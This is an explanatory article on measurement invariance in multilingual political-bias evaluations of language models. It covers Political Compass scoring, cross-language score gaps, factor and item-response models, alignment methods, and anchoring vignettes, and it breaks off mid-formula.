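# Measurement invariance for political bias evaluations of multilingual models

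## What a political-bias score is and why it may differ between languages

To evaluate a language model for political bias, researchers give it political questions or writing tasks and convert its output into a score, usually a position on a left-right scale. They have done this with chatbots since the winter of 2022–23. Because one chatbot serves people in dozens of languages, many researchers now repeat the test in several languages and compare the scores. The comparison is valid only if the test measures the same thing, in the same way, in each language. Survey researchers, who worried about this long before chatbots existed, call this property measurement invariance. If Swedes average 4 on a ten-point scale and Turks average 6, the two publics may disagree, or they may have understood the questions differently.

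A "political probe" is any test that turns a model's answers or texts into a political position or a measure of slant. There are three types of probe.

### Three families of political probe

Fixed questionnaires give every respondent the same statements, whatever the country. The best known is the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online quiz. Others draw on academic surveys. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses statements from the World Values Survey, which has recorded citizens' attitudes in many countries for decades.

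A second family of tests compares a model with a country's political parties. Before elections, many voters use a voting advice application, a website that matches them to parties by their answers to statements about current policy. Researchers give a model the same statements and compute which parties it agrees with most. *Large Means Left* (2025) does this with German parties, and *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, by Weeber, Ceron and Padó, gives models such statements in five languages. A result like "closest to the Greens" has a definite meaning for a German voter but no obvious counterpart in Brazil.

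The third family uses running text. Researchers may have a model write essays on disputed issues and then classify the stance of each essay. They may also measure a kind of slant without asking the model for opinions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured the probability that models assign to the manifestos and speeches of different parties. Ten models assigned lower probability to text from far-right and nationalist parties than to text from social democrats.

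### From a statement to a coordinate

The Political Compass Test (PCT) went online in 2000. It has 62 statements on the respondent's country and the world, the economy, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree"; there is no neutral option. They receive an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, while positive scores mean right and authoritarian.

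In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked models "What is your opinion on the following proposition", followed by a statement such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and four numbered options. Most chatbots of the time did not choose an option. One version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model family behind the first ChatGPT, gave a valid answer to one statement out of 62, and three other GPT versions gave none. Researchers therefore add an instruction to choose, sometimes as blunt as telling the model it must pick an option "or I will lose my job". The model then prints an answer such as "2) Disagree", and a program records the choice.

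Each possible answer to a statement has a weight. Disagreeing that the rich pay too much tax counts toward the left, and disagreeing strongly may count for a different amount. The program adds up the weights of the chosen answers to the economic statements and rescales the sum to give the economic coordinate. It calculates the social coordinate from the social statements in the same way. Researchers use reconstructed scoring schemes that differ slightly. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) counts 17 economic statements and 45 social ones, whereas *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) counts 18 and 43, plus one that affects neither axis.

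In survey statistics, the statement about taxes is called an *item*. The economic items are supposed to measure a *construct*, economic left-right position, which researchers never observe directly. They do observe that people who want lower taxes also tend to want fewer regulations and private medical care. A statistical model can account for this pattern by assuming that one unobserved quantity, a *latent variable*, influences all the answers. The coordinate is an estimate of that variable.

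The pattern may be weaker or absent in a language model. In an example from Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT item that people who can work and refuse to "should not expect society's support". It also agreed with a World Values Survey item that government should take more responsibility for seeing that everyone is provided for. The first answer is right-leaning and the second is left-leaning, though the items cover much the same topic, so the position a researcher reports depends on which item the test includes.

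The test's publisher, The Political Compass, advertises its "universality" and describes its profiles as "applicable to all democracies", which amounts to a claim of measurement invariance. Faulborn and colleagues object that the makers have documented little about how they developed the statements or whom they tested them on, that some items are loaded, and that others, such as one about astrology, have no bearing on politics. Researchers still use the PCT. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on a range of tests. This is a fair defence of the finding that a model is somewhere left of centre, but it gives much less support to a claim that the model is three points further left in one language than in another.

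### The English-language audits of 2023 and 2024

By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found twelve articles that applied the PCT to language models. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten forced it to choose among the four options. Most of the articles placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant, often near (−5, −5). The prompts were mostly in English, but the conclusions were about "ChatGPT" and didn't mention a language.

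There were a few exceptions, including a GPT-3.5 version tested in Bangla. Feng and colleagues had let this version answer the English test in its own words and placed it at about (0, −4). Thapa and colleagues followed the same procedure with a Bangla translation and placed it at about (2, 3), which is on the right, authoritarian, and seven points higher on the social axis. Google's Bard, by contrast, stayed left-libertarian in English, German, Spanish and Catalan.

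Some audits went further and drew conclusions about whole electorates. In August 2023 the University of East Anglia announced that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain and President Lula in Brazil, citing a study led by Fabio Motoki of its business school. For Brazil, the study asked the model in English to impersonate Brazilian voters, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, even though Brazilians mostly ask their questions in Portuguese.

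OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 several times, so these audits no longer describe current products. But later researchers used the audits' English scores for GPT-3.5 as the baseline for judging newer models.

### One model, two coordinates

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT to five models. GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 on the economic axis in English, which is firmly on the left, and −0.87 in French, which is close to the centre. None of the other four models moved by as much as two points on this axis between English and French. GPT-3.5 is therefore an extreme case, but the size of its gap makes it a useful example, and there are at least five ways to explain it.

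Noise probably explains part of the French gap, but is very unlikely to explain all of it. Models produce text partly at random, and small changes in a prompt can move their answers a long way. When Röttger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, they got (−1.5, −1.9). When they told it to "state your opinion", they got (−3.2, −4.4). Both prompts were in English and meant the same thing, yet the two results are further apart than the PCT's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Still, the economic part of that shift is 1.7 points, while the French gap is 4.8. Random variation between runs doesn't account for the gap either, since its standard deviation across four runs was only about 1.1.

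The translation may have changed the statement. For the PCT item that good parents sometimes have to spank their children, a translator has to choose a verb for "spank", and a harsher verb will draw more disagreement even among people with the same views on discipline. Machine translation introduces cruder errors, and Lerner and Yvon point to evidence that some of them change the stance a sentence expresses. Translation alone does not adequately explain the gap for GPT-3.5 in French, because the gap remained when Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official French wording with an independent machine translation.

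A perfectly translated question can still mean something different in French politics. Whether the rich pay too much tax depends on how much they pay now, which differs by country. A French moderate and an American moderate could want the same amount of redistribution and still give opposite answers. Tests made for human voters provide evidence of this sort of problem. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, compared "electoral compasses" from several countries, all built on one two-dimensional map, and found that the map could not accommodate the differences between party systems.

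The model may also use the answer options differently in each language. If it tends to choose "agree" in French and "disagree" in English whenever it has no clear lean, its coordinate will differ between the two languages even if its opinions don't, unless the left-worded and right-worded items balance exactly. *Large Means Left* reports something close to this: models gave far fewer neutral answers, and more negative ones, to English versions of German statements than to the originals. (The English versions were translations, so wording may have contributed.) The PCT has no neutral option, so a model that would otherwise answer neutrally has to agree or disagree. Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a small Llama model from Meta almost always gave one in English but often failed to in Russian and Spanish, so its scores in those languages rest on fewer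 items.

Finally, the model may really behave differently in French, so that a user who asked about taxes in French would get more market-friendly replies than one who asked in English. Most readers interpret the two coordinates this way, and the explanation is plausible. French and English training data differ in quantity and political vocabulary, and developers may put more work into correcting a model's English answers than its French ones. But the two coordinates alone cannot establish this, because any of the other explanations, or a combination of them, could produce the same result. Survey statisticians use a series of increasingly strict tests to distinguish some of these explanations. The tests range from checking whether the items group into the same dimensions in each language to checking whether average positions can be compared.

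### Language, country, nationality and translation

Part of the confusion comes from the way researchers set up their experiments. With the item about taxing the rich, a researcher can change the prompt language by putting the question to the model in French. She can change the country the question is about by asking, in any language, about the rich in France. She can change the nationality assigned to the model by telling it, in English, to answer as a French citizen. Or she can change only the translation, by replacing one French wording with another. If an experiment makes two of these changes at once, researchers cannot tell which one moved the score.

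It is easy to mix the effect of language with the effects of other cues. The prompts in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) set the language of the conversation and also tell the model that it is "a <language> assistant". "French assistant" can mean an assistant that speaks French or one that is French. The Afrikaans version specifies an Afrikaans-*speaking* assistant, which is narrower but still gives the model a role along with the language. The mixing can also come from the country being studied. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) covers ten countries and uses English as the study language for Nigeria, so it cannot compare English with a local-language prompt there to separate the effect of language from that of the country's name.

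Better designs change one thing at a time. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the political compass*, varied prompt language and assigned nationality separately, for the 50 most populous countries, and concluded that language strongly influences the ideology a model displays. But they used machine translation, so each change of language also introduced unchecked wording. Gurgurov and colleagues instead took the test from the PCT website, which offers it in 14 languages, and translated only the sentences around each item. This keeps machine translation errors out of the items, though the items still reflect the choices of the website's translators.

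*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the country fixed by asking models about a single dispute, over islands in the Aegean, in both Turkish and Greek. Research on values outside party politics has gone furthest in separating language from country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) pairs each of four societies with each of four survey languages, so the language of a question does not reveal which society it concerns. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also varies the country where the model's developer is based. Chinese prompts, a Chinese persona and a Chinese developer each brought a model's answers slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents, but combining them had mixed effects. If the same holds for politics, researchers cannot estimate each effect separately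 and add them up.

### What a wrong comparison costs

Developers can use these scores to decide what to correct. Academics use them to track successive models, journalists report them, and regulators who want to know whether a chatbot favours one side have little other evidence. A faulty comparison can mislead all of them in two directions.

One risk is a false alarm. If the French gap came mostly from how the items read in French, a developer who took it at face value might retrain the model to give more left-wing answers in French, and so introduce a real slant. Similarly, researchers who compare a new model tested in Spanish with an old one tested in English may mistake a change of language for progress or decline. The test language can also affect rankings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared five models, which form ten pairs, and found that four or five pairs changed order when they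 moved from English to Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

The other error is false reassurance, where a model passes an English audit but still treats parties unevenly in Portuguese. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that this error is harder to correct because users of one language never see the answers given in another, so they don't complain about the difference or abandon the product over it. They add that scrutiny of political content is almost entirely in English, which gives companies more reason to take care over their English answers than over the rest. This claim about incentives is economic reasoning, and they have no data on what companies spend on each language. If they are right, though, Portuguese speakers can discover the difference only through a test that is comparable across the two languages.

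## Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Survey statisticians turn "the same thing, in the same way" into conditions on an equation. The equation is a factor model, and it describes how a latent position produces an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × latent position + error

For item $j$ in group $g$, with $\eta$ for the respondent's latent position, this becomes

$$y_{jg} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{jg}$$

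The groups can be countries or prompt languages. For example, the latent position could be economic left-right, with zero at the centre and higher numbers further right, and the item could be "The rich are too highly taxed", with answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The intercept $\nu$ is the average answer of respondents at the centre. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the average answer rises when the position moves one unit to the right. With an intercept of 2.5 and a loading of 0.8, respondents one unit left of centre average 1.7, slightly stronger than "disagree". The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects an answer, such as a misread word or randomness in a language model's output.

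The subscript $g$ lets the intercept and the loading differ between groups. Each level of invariance removes some of that freedom.

### What each level permits

Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same latent variables in every group. If items on taxes and trade unions form one dimension in one country and two unrelated dimensions in another, there is no common quantity to compare. If the dimensions do match, a researcher can say that both publics have an economic left-right dimension, but this does not justify numerical comparisons between them, according to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023). Even this weak condition can fail when a questionnaire is given to language models instead of people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi et al., 2023) found that the five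 factors of a personality test did not reappear in the models' answers.

Metric invariance adds the requirement that each item's loading is equal in both groups, $\lambda_{jA} = \lambda_{jB}$. One unit of latent position then corresponds to the same number of answer points in both groups, so researchers can compare relations and differences *within* groups. They can ask whether attitudes to immigration change more with age in Germany than in the United States, or whether two chatbots are further apart in French than in English. The question about age also requires that age affects the answers only through the latent position, which equal loadings don't show. Researchers still can't compare average positions between groups. Similarly, a rise of ten degrees is the same in Celsius and Kelvin, but the readings differ because the scales have different zeros.

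Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, $\nu_{jA} = \nu_{jB}$, which give both groups the same zero point. Researchers need scalar invariance, or a good substitute for it, to compare average positions, as in the claim "This chatbot is further left in English than in French." A "strict" level also requires equal error variances, but most researchers skip it because comparisons of averages don't depend on it.

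None of this requires the groups to have equal scores. Two publics can differ enormously on a perfectly invariant test.

### How faulty items produce a gap

Call the average latent positions of two groups $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$. Errors average out to zero, so the observed mean of an item in group A is $\nu_{jA} + \lambda_{jA}\alpha_A$, and likewise for B. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

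$$\mu_{jA} - \mu_{jB} = \lambda_{jB}(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\nu_{jA} - \nu_{jB}) + (\lambda_{jA} - \lambda_{jB})\,\alpha_A$$

The first term is the real difference, converted into answer points. The second comes from unequal intercepts and the third from unequal loadings. Under scalar invariance, the last two are zero. Otherwise, the observed gap is the sum of all three, and the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

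Suppose a test has ten items, all with loadings of 0.8 in both groups, and the two groups have the same latent mean. Three of the items have intercepts 0.4 higher in group A, perhaps because a translator softened the wording, so group A's average score is 3 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.12 higher. A researcher who assumes invariance will divide this gap by the loading and report that group A is 0.15 units further right, even though the latent means are equal. The error can also hide a real difference. If group A were 0.15 units further left, the two effects would cancel and the groups would have the same average score.

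If the same three items also have weaker loadings in group B, 0.5 instead of 0.8, and both groups have latent mean $\alpha$, the gap in the average score becomes $0.12 + 0.09\alpha$. At the centre the gap is still 0.12. It is 0.21 one unit to the right, 0.03 one unit to the left, and −0.06 two units to the left, where the false difference has changed sign. The weaker loadings also affect differences within the groups. Two respondents one unit apart differ by 0.8 points on the average score in group A, but by only 0.71 in group B. This matters for chatbots because most of them score some way left of centre, so a correction that researchers worked out on centrist respondents would be wrong for them.

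A larger sample, or more runs of the same language model, reduces the random error but does not change the 0.12.

### Ordered answers, item response theory and DIF

The equation above treats answers as numbers with equal distances between them, but "agree" may be much closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree". Statisticians can instead model the probability of each option. The usual choice for ordered answers is the graded response model, the most widely adopted model of its kind in psychological measurement according to *A Cumulative Ordered Spike-and-Slab Prior for Adaptive Dimension Selection* (2025). For an item with four options, the probability of choosing option $k$ or a higher one is

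$$P(Y_j \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_{jg}\eta - \tau_{jkg})}}, \qquad k = 2, 3, 4$$

Here $a$ serves as the loading, and three thresholds $\tau$ replace the single intercept. The probability of exactly "agree" is the probability of "agree" or higher minus the probability of "strongly agree".

If the threshold between "disagree" and "agree" is 0 in English, a respondent half a unit right of centre will choose "agree" or "strongly agree" 62 percent of the time on an item with $a = 1$. If the French wording raises that threshold to 0.8, the figure falls to 43 percent, even though the respondent's position is the same. A translation can also move only one threshold. If the French for "strongly agree" sounds more emphatic than the English, fewer people will choose it, but the other thresholds may not change. For the 62 items of the PCT, scalar invariance between two languages would require 186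 pairs of equal thresholds and 62 pairs of equal loadings.

The graded response model belongs to item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many educational tests. Researchers in that tradition usually work item by item and look for differential item functioning (DIF), where respondents with the same latent position answer an item differently because of their group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the difference in the log odds of a positive answer, at a given latent position, as

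$$\Delta_j(\eta) = \delta_j + \gamma_j\,\eta$$

If only $\delta$ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning the item is easier or harder to agree with by the same amount at every position. If $\gamma$ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and its size depends on the position, as it did with the unequal loadings above. Uniform DIF therefore corresponds to unequal intercepts or thresholds, and non-uniform DIF to unequal loadings. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) combines the DIF and invariance vocabularies for ordered answers and does not require researchers to know the groups in advance.

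Wallin and Huang stress that a difference in answers is not in itself DIF, since the groups may hold different views. DIF is a reason to reread an item, but it does not prove that the item is unfair.

### How researchers test for invariance

The standard procedure fits a sequence of factor models to all groups at once. The first, the configural model, gives every group its own loadings and intercepts. If it fits the data acceptably and the standardised loadings are not too small (0.3 or 0.4 is a common minimum), the researcher constrains the loadings to be equal across groups and fits the model again. Extra constraints never improve the raw fit, so the researcher checks how much worse it gets. If the loss is small, the researcher accepts metric invariance, constrains the intercepts to be equal as well, and makes the same comparison.

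A chi-square test can assess the loss of fit, but in large samples it rejects invariance because of differences too small to matter. Most researchers therefore look at two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the factor model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and its best value is 0. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the usual cut-offs, which Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007. An added set of constraints should not lower the CFI by more than 0.01 or raise the RMSEA by more than 0.015.

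*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) applied this procedure to a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, which a 2025 article had used to compare public trust in scientists. The questionnaire has twelve items, which form four factors. Requiring equal loadings added 536 constraints and barely worsened the fit, with the CFI falling from 0.956 to 0.950 and the RMSEA staying at 0.077. Requiring equal intercepts added another 536 and worsened the fit more, with the CFI falling to 0.921 and the RMSEA rising to 0.090. Yang and Ma accepted metric invariance and rejected scalar invariance, so the data supported comparing relationships between variables across countries, but not ranking the countries without further work.

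The result depends on the fit index. The CFI fell by nearly three times the permitted amount, but the RMSEA rose by 0.013, which is within its limit. These cut-offs are conventions drawn from simulations, and two of them can give different results for the same data. A good overall fit can also mask poor fit in particular countries. When Yang and Ma fitted the four-factor model to each country separately, using the survey's weights, the CFI was 0.984 in the United States and 0.591 in Albania. Only 37 of the 68 countries met the looser of two standards, compared with 56 without the weights. Restricting the comparison to the 24 countries with the best fit did not solve the problem, because equal intercepts still lowered the CFI by 0.020.

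A failed invariance test doesn't show why invariance failed. *Measurement Invariance* (Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes construct bias, where the concept differs between cultures; method bias, which comes from the sampling, the mode of interview or the answer scale; and item bias, which comes from a poor translation or a local connotation. These correspond roughly to the rival explanations for GPT-3.5's gap between English and French. A test of scalar invariance can show that particular items function differently in French, but finding out why requires examining the wording or running an experiment that changes it.

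### Partial invariance, approximate invariance and alignment

Surveys of many countries rarely achieve full scalar invariance, and statisticians have developed several ways to go on without it.

The oldest approach is partial invariance, in which the researcher lets the faulty items have different loadings and intercepts in each group and holds those of the other items equal across groups. In the worked example, freeing the three softened items would leave seven sound ones, and the false gap of 0.12 would disappear. A common rule is that two invariant items are enough. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few studies have found this too lenient, while a detailed simulation from 2019 found that partial invariance works under a range of conditions. Comparing many countries is harder, because if different items are faulty in different countries, Spain and Italy may be compared on different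 items than Spain and Greece.

Approximate invariance allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes beforehand that these differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01, for instance, means expecting 95 percent of the differences to lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. This suits data with many small differences in both directions. It works badly when a few differences are large, because the assumption pulls the parameters of the deviant items toward the average and distorts the parameters of the invariant items.

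Alignment is designed for data with a few large discrepancies. It starts from the configural model, in which the groups' latent means and variances are arbitrary. An algorithm then chooses the means and variances that make as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal across groups, and concentrates the remaining differences in a few items. The fit is exactly that of the configural model, since the algorithm only reallocates differences between the groups and the items. As a rule of thumb, alignment is trustworthy when fewer than 20 percent of the parameters differ, though Leitgöb and colleagues point to cases where it succeeds with half of them different. Its success depends on whether the true pattern is also the simplest one, as it is when three of the ten items are softened. If the translator had softened six of the ten by 0.4, alignment would give the wrong answer, because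 the simplest account would be that group A is half a unit further right and the four sound items are faulty.

In the data on trust in scientists, the partial-invariance model did not converge. Alignment gave usable results for two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. Yang and Ma compared a country ranking based on the aligned scores with one based on the original twelve-item score. The rankings were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.971, but 62 of the 68 countries changed place. The median move was three places, and the largest was 15.

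Most of this movement comes from the choice of items rather than from the correction for non-invariance. The aligned score uses only six of the twelve items, and when Yang and Ma ranked countries on a plain average of those six, the result differed from the original ranking by just as much. Aligning the six items then moved 36 countries, typically by one place, though one moved by 11. The choice of items also mostly explains why a negative association with populist attitudes to science appeared with the original score but not with the aligned one, since the two six-item scores did not differ significantly on it. The correction also covers only the half of the questionnaire that alignment could handle.

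### A shift in every item

All these methods find items that behave differently *from other items*. None can detect a distortion that affects every item alike.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Move everyone in one group to the right by an amount $c$, so that $\eta$ becomes $\eta + c$. At the same time lower each item's intercept in that group by $a_j c$. The two changes cancel:

$$a_j(\eta + c) + d_j - a_j c = a_j\eta + d_j$$

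where $d_j$ is the item's intercept. Every respondent gives every answer with the same probability as before, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. In one of them the group holds different views, and in the other the items function differently. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that, for a standard model with equal loadings, three or more items and large groups, this shift is the *only* thing the data leave undetermined. Unfortunately it is the quantity that a comparison of averages is meant to estimate.

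To choose between the descriptions, a researcher needs an anchor, an item known to work the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with five items. Three are sound, and the other two are easier to agree with in the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8. The table is for the case where the two groups have the same average position.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Difference in average position |
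|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 taken as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict the same answers. In the second, the worst item looks unbiased, the three sound items look biased, and there is a difference of 0.8 that is absent from the first. The gaps between items are the same in both rows, with item 5 always 0.8 above item 1. The data can therefore show that these two items disagree, but not which one is biased.

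A researcher without an anchor can assume that most items are free of DIF and choose the description with the smallest total of absolute DIF effects. Here this gives the correct description because the median effect is zero. Alignment relies on a similar assumption. But the assumption is about translators and respondents, and researchers cannot confirm it from the answers.

The European Social Survey interviews people in some thirty countries every two years. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in its tenth round replaced interviewers with an online questionnaire. Expressed trust in other people and in political institutions fell sharply in those countries, then recovered in the next round, when the interviewers returned. There was no such drop in countries that had kept their interviewers. The most likely explanation is that people express more trust when they are talking to someone.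 Bratt found that alignment did not detect the problem. Among countries present in rounds nine to eleven, the share of differing parameters for political trust was 27 percent in the ninth round, 18 percent in the tenth and 23 percent in the eleventh. By this measure, the countries were most comparable in the compromised round. This result follows from the algebra if the absence of an interviewer lowered all the trust items by similar amounts.

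A measure can pass an invariance test despite a large distortion, as long as the distortion is even. Bratt's result is strong evidence against the claim by Leitgöb and colleagues that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures are comparable.

If agreement with every item counts as a right-wing answer, a language model's tendency to agree more readily in French looks exactly like a move to the right. If agreement counts as left-wing on half the items, the same tendency moves scores on the two halves in opposite directions, which makes it detectable. Balanced wording does not help when a French prompt moves all the scores in the same political direction. Addressing that requires holding something outside the answers fixed. Survey researchers sometimes do this with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates.

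### Does it matter?

Some researchers think invariance testing has become an obstacle to good comparative work. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) drew on their research on "emancipative values", which concern freedom of choice and equality of opportunity. They argued that the items of such a scale may hardly correlate among individuals while the country averages are still closely linked to other features of a society. They proposed judging a measure by these external links instead of by its internal coherence. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that the usual standard leads scholars to discard measures with strong links of this kind.

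Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues make the fullest version of the case in *Non-Invariance* (2023, first online in 2021). Their central point is arithmetical. If nearly everybody in a country chooses "strongly agree", the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything, and the estimated loadings will differ from those in a country with mixed opinions, even though nobody has misunderstood the question. Non-invariance is then a by-product of real differences in averages on a scale with fixed ends, and it leaves the links between country scores and other variables intact.

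Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that factor models for ordered answers, with thresholds instead of intercepts, already deal with scales that have ends. They also rejected the appeal to external links, arguing that such links presuppose comparability. For example, if people in rich countries tend to choose higher options on every item, whatever their values, the country averages will correlate with national income, just as a theory about wealth and values predicts, but the correlation will be an artefact of how people use the scale. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, made a similar argument with simulations and data from the World Values Survey, although they agreed that relying narrowly on factor models can mislead. In a rejoinder, *Against the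 Mainstream*, Welzel's side offered a mathematical proof of the arithmetical point.

The dispute has since spread to psychology. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, argue that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness in tests used to select individuals, and that it is poorly suited to studying societies. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, accept that invariance should not be a precondition for comparing groups, but doubt that correlations with outside indices can adequately replace it.

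Bratt's data, which cover 39 countries, 11 rounds and nearly 547,000 respondents, partly support Welzel's side. Within each round, plain country averages of the trust items correlated with aligned scores at 0.98 or more, so the correction made little difference to a rough ordering of countries. It made more difference to changes over time within a country, where the correlation for political trust was 0.90 in Britain and only 0.79 in Belgium. The plain averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow. Welzel and colleagues expect errors to cancel when researchers average over many people, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors as it does random ones.

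On balance, Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed invariance test does not show that people understood the questions differently. But their remedy is of limited use for language models, because a correlation across dozens of countries can stay high even if two or three of them are badly misplaced. Someone evaluating a chatbot typically has only a handful of languages and wants to know the size of a particular gap, such as the one between GPT-3.5's English and French scores. Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument for that purpose.

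### If the score is only an index

The factor model assumes that a latent position *causes* the answers, which makes the measure reflective. Other useful scores are formative measures, or indexes, which are made up of their parts without a hidden variable that makes the parts move together. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the units that people drink as beer, wine and spirits, and the total is meaningful even if beer drinkers never touch wine.

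Welzel and colleagues say that measures of values are indices of this kind. If so, low correlations between the items are not a defect, and differences in loadings between countries do not matter. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues have not given enough theoretical support for this view and have ignored its drawbacks. One drawback is that researchers lose their main internal check. When several items have a common cause, researchers can notice an item that does not fit with the others, but they cannot do this with an index because there is no reason to expect its items to agree.

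The same objection applies to the PCT's economic coordinate. A language model's answers on issues such as taxes, regulation and trade may have no common cause. They could come from separate patterns in its training data, or from corrections that developers made topic by topic. The coordinate would then summarise positions on a particular list of issues, much as a consumer price index summarises the prices of a particular basket of goods.

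Treating the PCT as an index changes what is required for its scores to be comparable across languages. If a glass of beer is twice as large in one country as in another, researchers have to convert glasses to units of alcohol before comparing counts. Similarly, each PCT item has to state the same proposition in every language, and "agree" has to express the same degree of agreement. The list of issues has to cover economic policy equally well in each country, and the weights have to be the same everywhere. Researchers have to check most of this item by item, because a factor model can't establish it. They also can't rely on partial invariance. When several items reflect the same thing, the others can make up for a faulty one, but an index without its tax item no longer covers taxes.

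The weights are also a practical problem, because research teams use slightly different reconstructions of the PCT's scoring. Adding or dropping one economic item should make little difference if the economic score reflects a latent position. But if the score is an index, teams that count different items have measured slightly different things, and their coordinates are not strictly comparable even within English.

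## What surveys of citizens show about left and right across countries

Large international surveys, such as the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale, and political scientists have used the national averages to rank countries' publics. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, mention a 1998 study that described the Irish public as the most right-wing, followed by the German and the Belgian. Factor models cannot check such a ranking because they compare several items with one another, and the left-right scale is a single item.

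### Three ways the scale can fail to travel

People may base their placement on the left-right scale on policies, but party loyalty, long-held values and social position also predict it. If most left-wingers in one country use the label because they have always voted socialist, and most in another because they want higher taxes, the two countries' average placements measure different things. Some people have little basis for an answer. In surveys that Lin and Lee ran between 2017 and 2019, about a fifth of respondents in Canada and Britain had never heard of left and right in politics or were not familiar with the terms, compared with 6 percent in Germany.

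People who do think of policies when they call themselves left-wing or right-wing may have different policies in mind. A woman who wants generous welfare and little immigration may call herself left-wing if her country argues mainly about welfare, and right-wing if it argues mainly about immigration.

Finally, people can agree on what left and right mean and still use the numbers differently, so the same views might be a 4 in one country and a 2 in another. Even within one country, people's answers can change when the scale does. Pew Research Center's *Small changes in survey scales can matter when measuring political ideology* describes an experiment in which French respondents used a seven-point scale and later a five-point one with options such as "leaning left". Of those who had placed themselves on the right of the seven-point scale, 21 percent later chose "left" or "leaning left", more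 than the 13 percent who moved to the centre. Some of them may have misread which end of the scale was left. If such mistakes are more common in some countries than in others, they will distort comparisons of averages.

### How anchoring vignettes work

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a way to detect and correct differences in how respondents use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people or parties on the same scale. The imaginary cases are presented in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, if one country's citizens give them all higher numbers, they are probably using the scale differently.

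Suppose a survey describes a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party, and asks respondents to place the parties and themselves on a left-right scale. Two respondents in different countries both place themselves at 6. One places the parties at 2, 5 and 8, so she is between the centrist and right-wing parties. The other places them at 4, 7 and 9, so he is between the left-wing and centrist parties. She is therefore further right than he is, even though they placed themselves at the same number.

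The simplest correction replaces each person's own number with their position among the vignettes. If $y$ is the self-rating and $z_1 < z_2 < z_3$ are the same person's ratings of the three parties, the corrected score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & y < z_1 \\ 2 & y = z_1 \\ 3 & z_1 < y < z_2 \\ 4 & y = z_2 \\ 5 & z_2 < y < z_3 \\ 6 & y = z_3 \\ 7 & y > z_3 \end{cases}$$

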